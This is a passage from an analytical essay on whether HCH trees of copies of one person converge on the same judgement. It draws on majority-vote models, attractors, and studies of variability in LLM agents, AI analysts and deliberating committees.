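When d is small, d³ is negligible and each level multiplies the tilt by 1.5(1 − 2e). The tilt grows only if this factor is above 1, which requires e to be below 1/6. With e = 0.1, for example, the evening tree settles at about 85% "yes" and the Sunday tree at about 15%. If e is 1/6 or more, every level shrinks the tilt, and both trees approach 50/50 even if all the bottom copies agree.

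It is therefore not enough for the starting conditions to wash out. If Hugh is careless, they wash out because his trees lose all information, and the trees' answers are alike only in being random. A defender of HCH needs trees whose answers depend on Hugh's reasons but not on his mood.

A wrong starting answer can wash out if copies can check the question directly. Suppose each copy has a probability r of verifying the right answer, and otherwise goes with the majority. If x is the probability of the wrong answer at one level, at the next it is (1 − r)(3x² − 2x³), which is x multiplied by (1 − r)(3x − 2x²). The largest value of 3x − 2x² is 9/8, at x = 3/4. If r is above 1/9, the multiplier is therefore always below 1, and the wrong answer dies out even if every copy at the bottom gives it. So if more than one copy in nine looks up how fast Parkinson's disease advances, they can correct a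 whole tree of Hughs. It is unclear whether this helps with the question of what Hugh owes his mother, because it is unclear what he would look up.

### Where the model departs from real deliberation

The calculation assumes that the three copies a parent consults vary independently. Memories that every copy shares don't break this assumption, because they are already part of p. But the parent writes the question for all three, and a careless phrase may push their answers in the same direction. Suppose that the three give identical answers with probability c and vary independently otherwise. Each level then multiplies a small tilt by (1 − 2e)(1.5 − 0.5c). This factor shrinks as c grows, so shared accidents make it harder for the tree to preserve any view, good or bad. With c = 1/2, the tilt survives only if e is below 1/10.

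Real parents can also read their copies' reasons instead of just counting votes, and one copy may find an argument that persuades everyone who reads it. If a parent says "yes" whenever any of his three copies reports the argument, the probability of "yes" rises from p for each copy to 1 − (1 − p)³ for the parent. An argument that 1% of the bottom copies find would reach the top of a six-level tree 99.9% of the time. The calm and the frightened tree would both return "yes", as long as each had some chance of finding the argument.

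This mechanism helps the defender most, because it explains how deliberation could overcome a bad start. But a false argument that Hugh can't resist could produce convergence just as well, so whether convergence is good depends on why the argument spreads.

### Attractors

Alignment researchers who discuss HCH borrow the term "attractor" from dynamical systems. An attractor is a small set of messages where anyone who reads one message in the set writes another message in the set. Very sad text would be an attractor if people who read it reliably wrote very sad text themselves. In HCH, questions can carry features like sadness down the tree, and answers can carry them up.

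Suppose one copy answers the question about the promise in the language of duty. His parent reads the answer and describes the whole decision as a matter of duty, and so does the copy above. If another copy writes about money instead, but his parent has two other replies about duty, the parent may bring the discussion back to duty. This ability to recover from deviations distinguishes a strong attractor from something people merely repeat. The hypnotic "universal answer" would probably be a poor attractor, since one miscopied phrase might stop it from working. Ordinary human habits are likelier candidates, such as a way of framing a problem, an emotional tone, a joke people want to share, a conspiracy theory, or an argument for working on some other problem.

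Few features of a message will survive every reader, so it makes sense to treat attractors as probable and limited in lifetime. If each copy in a chain has a 90% chance of preserving a feature, the feature survives ten levels about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance, it survives ten levels about 90% of the time.

Attractors can be useful, since careful answers may encourage more careful answers. But the habits that keep reasoning careful about pensions may not keep it careful about promises, so there is no reason to expect one attractor to contain good reasoning about everything. The greater danger arises when Hugh tries hardest to be open-minded and asks a large tree for whatever would change his mind, because the replies that reach him will be those best at persuading copies of Hugh.

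One answer to this worry is that people already face attractors. A researcher who thinks for thirty years also passes messages to his future self, so if HCH is doomed for this reason, ordinary research may be too. The comparison is only partly fair, because a researcher retains far more from one day to the next than a copy can put in a written reply, and he argues with people who don't share his weaknesses. A tree that mixed several people would restore some of that variety, but its answer would no longer be Hugh's alone.

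### Asking the same mind twice

We could measure which side of the model's threshold Hugh falls on by giving him the same three replies on two occasions and checking whether he draws the same conclusion. If he departs from the majority with probability e, independently each time, his two conclusions differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is about 28% at the threshold of e = 1/6. A lower rate of disagreement would mean that a tree of majority votes amplifies small tilts, while a higher rate would mean that it loses them.

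This comparison is hard to carry out with a real Hugh because people remember their earlier answers, but language models can start afresh. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports tests of six models on data analysis, with two ways of prompting and four levels of randomness. The output differed even between runs with identical settings. However, the models wrote their code in one attempt, so the tests don't show whether reviewing the work would have made the outputs more alike.

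On longer tasks, runs begin to differ early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of AI agents on programming tasks. For the model Qwen3-32B, the median point at which two runs of the same task diverged was the ninth token (a word or piece of a word) under the default setting, and the 32nd under the setting that should nearly eliminate randomness. Two runs on one task shared their first 93 tokens, then one searched the code more widely and solved the problem.

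Once two texts differ, everything the model writes afterwards depends on different earlier text, but the two can differ in every sentence and still recommend the same thing. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, studied this distinction in a committee of five copies of one model, which spent 20 rounds choosing among three designs for universal health coverage. They removed all randomness, so an undisturbed committee reproduced its discussion exactly. They then disturbed the model's internal state while it was choosing a token.

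The disturbance changed the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the model's second choice was close to its first, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the first choice was clearly ahead. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai then followed 15 of the changed discussions to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but the final decision changed in only 3. Because they had selected these cases, the result shows that a stray word can change a verdict, but not how often.

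The same reasoning applies to a copy of Hugh who hesitates between "I'll look after her" and "I'll see that she's all right". If every process in his brain were deterministic, a given tree would always return the same verdict. But a slightly different Hugh might choose the other phrase, so a verdict that had depended on chance could depend on starting conditions instead.

### Analysts who work alone

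In HCH, the copies who answer questions for the same parent (sibling nodes) don't see one another's work. Studies in which many analysts receive the same data show how much people agree when they work in isolation like this.

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, recruited 29 teams with 61 analysts to test whether soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates of the odds ratio ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and much of the variation therefore came from defensible choices.

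Different people made those choices, but for HCH it matters more whether copies of one mind would make them differently. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Four language models analysed the soccer data and two other datasets in 4,946 separate runs. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also checked all the work under separate instructions and accepted 3,303 runs. Results still varied widely among the accepted runs, and on a question about television news and political views, even the direction of the effect differed.

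Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some runs received a neutral description of the hypothesis, some a remark that it was plausible or implausible, and some encouragement to look for supporting results. Between the most sceptical instructions and the strongest encouragement, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Checking the work narrowed this gap but didn't close it. Remarks about plausibility alone made a modest difference. By analogy, a Hugh who expects the answer "yes" may do less damage to the inquiry than one who wants that answer and searches until he finds it.

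The same experiment is some evidence that a fuller specification helps. When the researchers gave the models one human team's documented method for the soccer data, the results clustered around that team's estimate. But the models may have known the published findings, since in a few pilot runs they had recalled them instead of analysing the data. The team that wrote the method had also already made the contested choices.

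Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, identify those choices more precisely. They had 150 AI agents test six hypotheses on the same ten years of stock-market data. When testing whether trading volume had risen, agents who counted the dollars traded found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while agents who counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variance. Among agents who had made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points.

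The evidence includes a real case in which, as in the majority tree, each approach gave a nearly certain answer but the two answers were opposite. Using more agents would have measured both answers more precisely without bringing them closer. Hugh faces a similar choice if "better off" can mean either that his mother is safer or that she is happier.

After the agents reviewed one another's work in writing, 42% changed their measure, but the spread of estimates barely changed. They then read the five top-rated reports, and the spread fell by 80 to 99% within the measures on which they converged. Gao and Xiao attribute most of this to imitation. If the agents had been persuaded by argument, most of them should have switched in the same direction. But on trading volume, 87% of those who had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars.

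Isolation therefore protects HCH from one kind of false agreement, but using copies of one person can produce another. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used a method based on relative changes that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study, though the instructions may have encouraged this. Copies of Hugh who never confer might likewise agree because none of them thinks of an alternative.

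### Parallel worlds

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested what happens when people can see earlier answers. They recruited 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans for two experiments and divided each experiment's participants among ten separate "worlds". Participants gave opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar political and cultural issues. In eight worlds they could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, and in the other two they could not.

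In the first experiment, seeing earlier answers more than doubled the difference between the parties and made it hard to predict which party would agree more. Macy and colleagues found that on 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely to agree in one world and Republicans in another. The later division in a world correlated much more strongly with the views of its first ten people (0.67) than with the division among people who had answered independently (0.18). Within any one world, the parties would have seemed to hold firm, opposed principles, even though chance had largely determined which side each party took.

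The second experiment asked participants to explain and predict each party's position before giving their own opinion. This weakened the influence of earlier answers. The correlation with the first ten people's answers fell to 0.42, and the independent answers became the better predictor, at 0.69. Macy and colleagues conclude that the outcome becomes unpredictable when social influence is stronger than the appeal of the issue. They had chosen issues on which few people held firm views, so the result is a poor guide to questions on which Hugh has strong convictions.

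HCH resembles the worlds without influence as long as a parent sends out his questions separately. But if he asks several copies about the promise in turn, and mentions each copy's reply when he asks the next, the first reply can start a cascade. In strong HCH, a shared memory could also start one without anyone intending it.

The experiment's design also suggests a remedy. In an earlier study of music downloads, the worlds with influence had been slowly converging on the worlds without it. Macy and colleagues explain that each download of an unpopular song raised its chart position and made further downloads more likely, so departures from the trend accumulated. In their own experiment, they therefore showed participants only which party was ahead, which hid such departures until there were enough of them to reverse the lead.

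The majority tree also hides the size of the lead, because each copy passes up only "yes" or "no". Each copy could instead report the share of bottom copies beneath him who said "yes". With 6,561 copies at the bottom, as in the eight-level tree, Hugh at the root would then see about 55% on the evening and 45% on Sunday, give or take 0.6 points. The two trees would still differ, but Hugh would see in both that the question was close.

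### Committees that argue for twenty rounds

Deliberation might still remove the effects of chance and starting conditions where isolated judgement can't, because participants can correct one another over many rounds. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with committees of five language models on 12 policy scenarios. In one set of experiments they removed all randomness, so repeated runs were identical. They then wrote 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in phrasing or layout. Over 20 rounds, the preferences of committees given different versions drifted apart, and their final decisions often differed.

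Small changes in the text often affected the decision less when the same models judged each scenario once and independently than when they discussed it. This was especially so in the most fragile scenarios, but it did not hold everywhere. Wording already made some difference to individual judgements, and discussion increased that difference on average.

Commercial models gave varying results even with identical text and the least random settings available. On one health scenario, Shimao and colleagues measured how fast repeated runs diverged between rounds 3 and 20. At the fitted rates, the distance between runs grew by a factor of about 1.5 for five copies of one model without assigned roles, 2.5 for copies with different roles, and 5 for a committee of different models without roles. The copies without roles most resemble a group of Hughs, and their runs diverged the least of these. Assigning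 one copy to argue for his career and another for his mother might bring out more considerations but make the verdict less predictable.

Cutting the number of past arguments the models could reread from 15 to 3 also slowed the separation in all four scenarios tested. Weak HCH limits memory even more, since each copy receives one question and never rereads a long debate. These experiments are therefore stronger evidence against strong HCH, which has conversations and shared memory, than against weak HCH.

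There is also evidence that agents' underlying beliefs pull deliberation back. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) proposes a model in which each agent has an underlying belief, its anchor, which may differ from the belief it states at the start. Groups often ended up more confident than any member had been at first, which simple averaging can't explain, but they settled within the range of the inferred anchors. If Hugh has an anchor on the career question, many trees with different opening remarks might return to it. They would then converge, as Christiano hoped, provided that Hugh's anchor is the same on Sunday as on the evening after the fall.

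### Hugh's mood, his reading and the date

In ordinary reflection, a person can wait for a bad mood to pass. Waiting helps much less in HCH because every copy starts from the same moment. Suppose Hugh is afraid at that moment, and half of his fear fades every twelve hours. If he thinks for three days, less than 2% of it remains. If each copy in the tree thinks for only an hour, each still has 94% of it at the end. A million such copies together do more than a century of thinking, but all of it takes place within an hour of the starting moment, while most of the fear remains.

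The majority model understates this problem because it lets Hugh's mood affect only the copies at the bottom. In the careless tree with e = 0.2, that effect fades at higher levels. But if fear adds two percentage points to the probability of "yes" at every level, that probability settles at about 66%. Adding more levels doesn't remove the effect, since each new copy brings the same mood. Giving each copy more time should help more than adding copies.

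Differences in recent reading are easier to deal with. If Hugh has just read an article about engineers who regretted leaving work, and another version of him has read about the last years of a neglected parent, each can read the other's article. Any remaining difference is due to the order of reading or to what each did in between. Designers could also have different copies read the two articles in different orders, but they would then be choosing the articles.

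Copies of Hugh made on different dates may differ in both mood and knowledge. A Hugh copied in June may know that his mother fell in May, that the first carer resigned, and that his firm is about to close his department. If he disagrees with the Hugh copied in March, he may simply be better informed. A fair comparison would tell the March copy those facts. If the two still disagreed after days of thought, Hugh's values would have changed over the spring, and choosing a copying date would mean choosing between his earlier and later values.

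### What would show convergence

Researchers can learn a good deal before they build a large tree. They could give a single copy three replies, vary how many of them are "yes", and record how often he then says "yes". Let a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ be these probabilities after zero, one, two and three "yes" replies. If the replies are independent, the probability at the next level is

F(p) = a₀(1 − p)³ + 3a₁p(1 − p)² + 3a₂p²(1 − p) + a₃p³.

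Repeating this calculation predicts where the tree will settle. Suppose that Hugh follows a unanimous set of replies 95% of the time, in either direction. If he follows a two-to-one majority 80% of the time, the tree settles at about 87% or 13% "yes", depending on the direction of the initial tilt. If he follows such a majority 70% of the time, the tree settles at 50/50 from any start, so a modest difference in his deference to majorities can determine whether an initial tilt grows or washes out.

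Suppose instead that Hugh says "yes" 2%, 5%, 40% and 80% of the time after zero, one, two and three "yes" replies, because he finds the reasons for "no" stronger when he reads them. The tree then settles on "no" about 98% of the time from any start, which is the kind of result the defender wants. Researchers would have to measure these probabilities in a frightened Hugh as well as a calm one, since fear could change how he weighs the replies. The tree converges only if both sets of probabilities lead to nearly the same final split between "yes" and "no".

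Running actual trees of increasing depth would test the prediction, because real replies contain reasons as well as votes. Researchers could combine two moods, two articles and two dates to get eight starting conditions, then repeat the runs under each. The difference between conditions should shrink as the copies get more time and help, and the shared verdict should be more decisive than a coin toss.

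Even then, all eight trees might have settled into the same attractor. To test this, researchers could plant both sound arguments and attractive but fallacious ones at the bottom of the tree, on questions with known answers. If the sound arguments reach the top and the fallacious ones don't, agreement among the trees is evidence of good reasoning. If both kinds reach the top equally often, the trees agree because Hugh is persuadable in the same way every time. For the career question, the planted argument might be that his promise bound him only to see that his mother was well cared for. If Hugh accepts it on Sunday and again on the evening after the fall, for reasons he can state both times, he has converged on at least that part of the decision.
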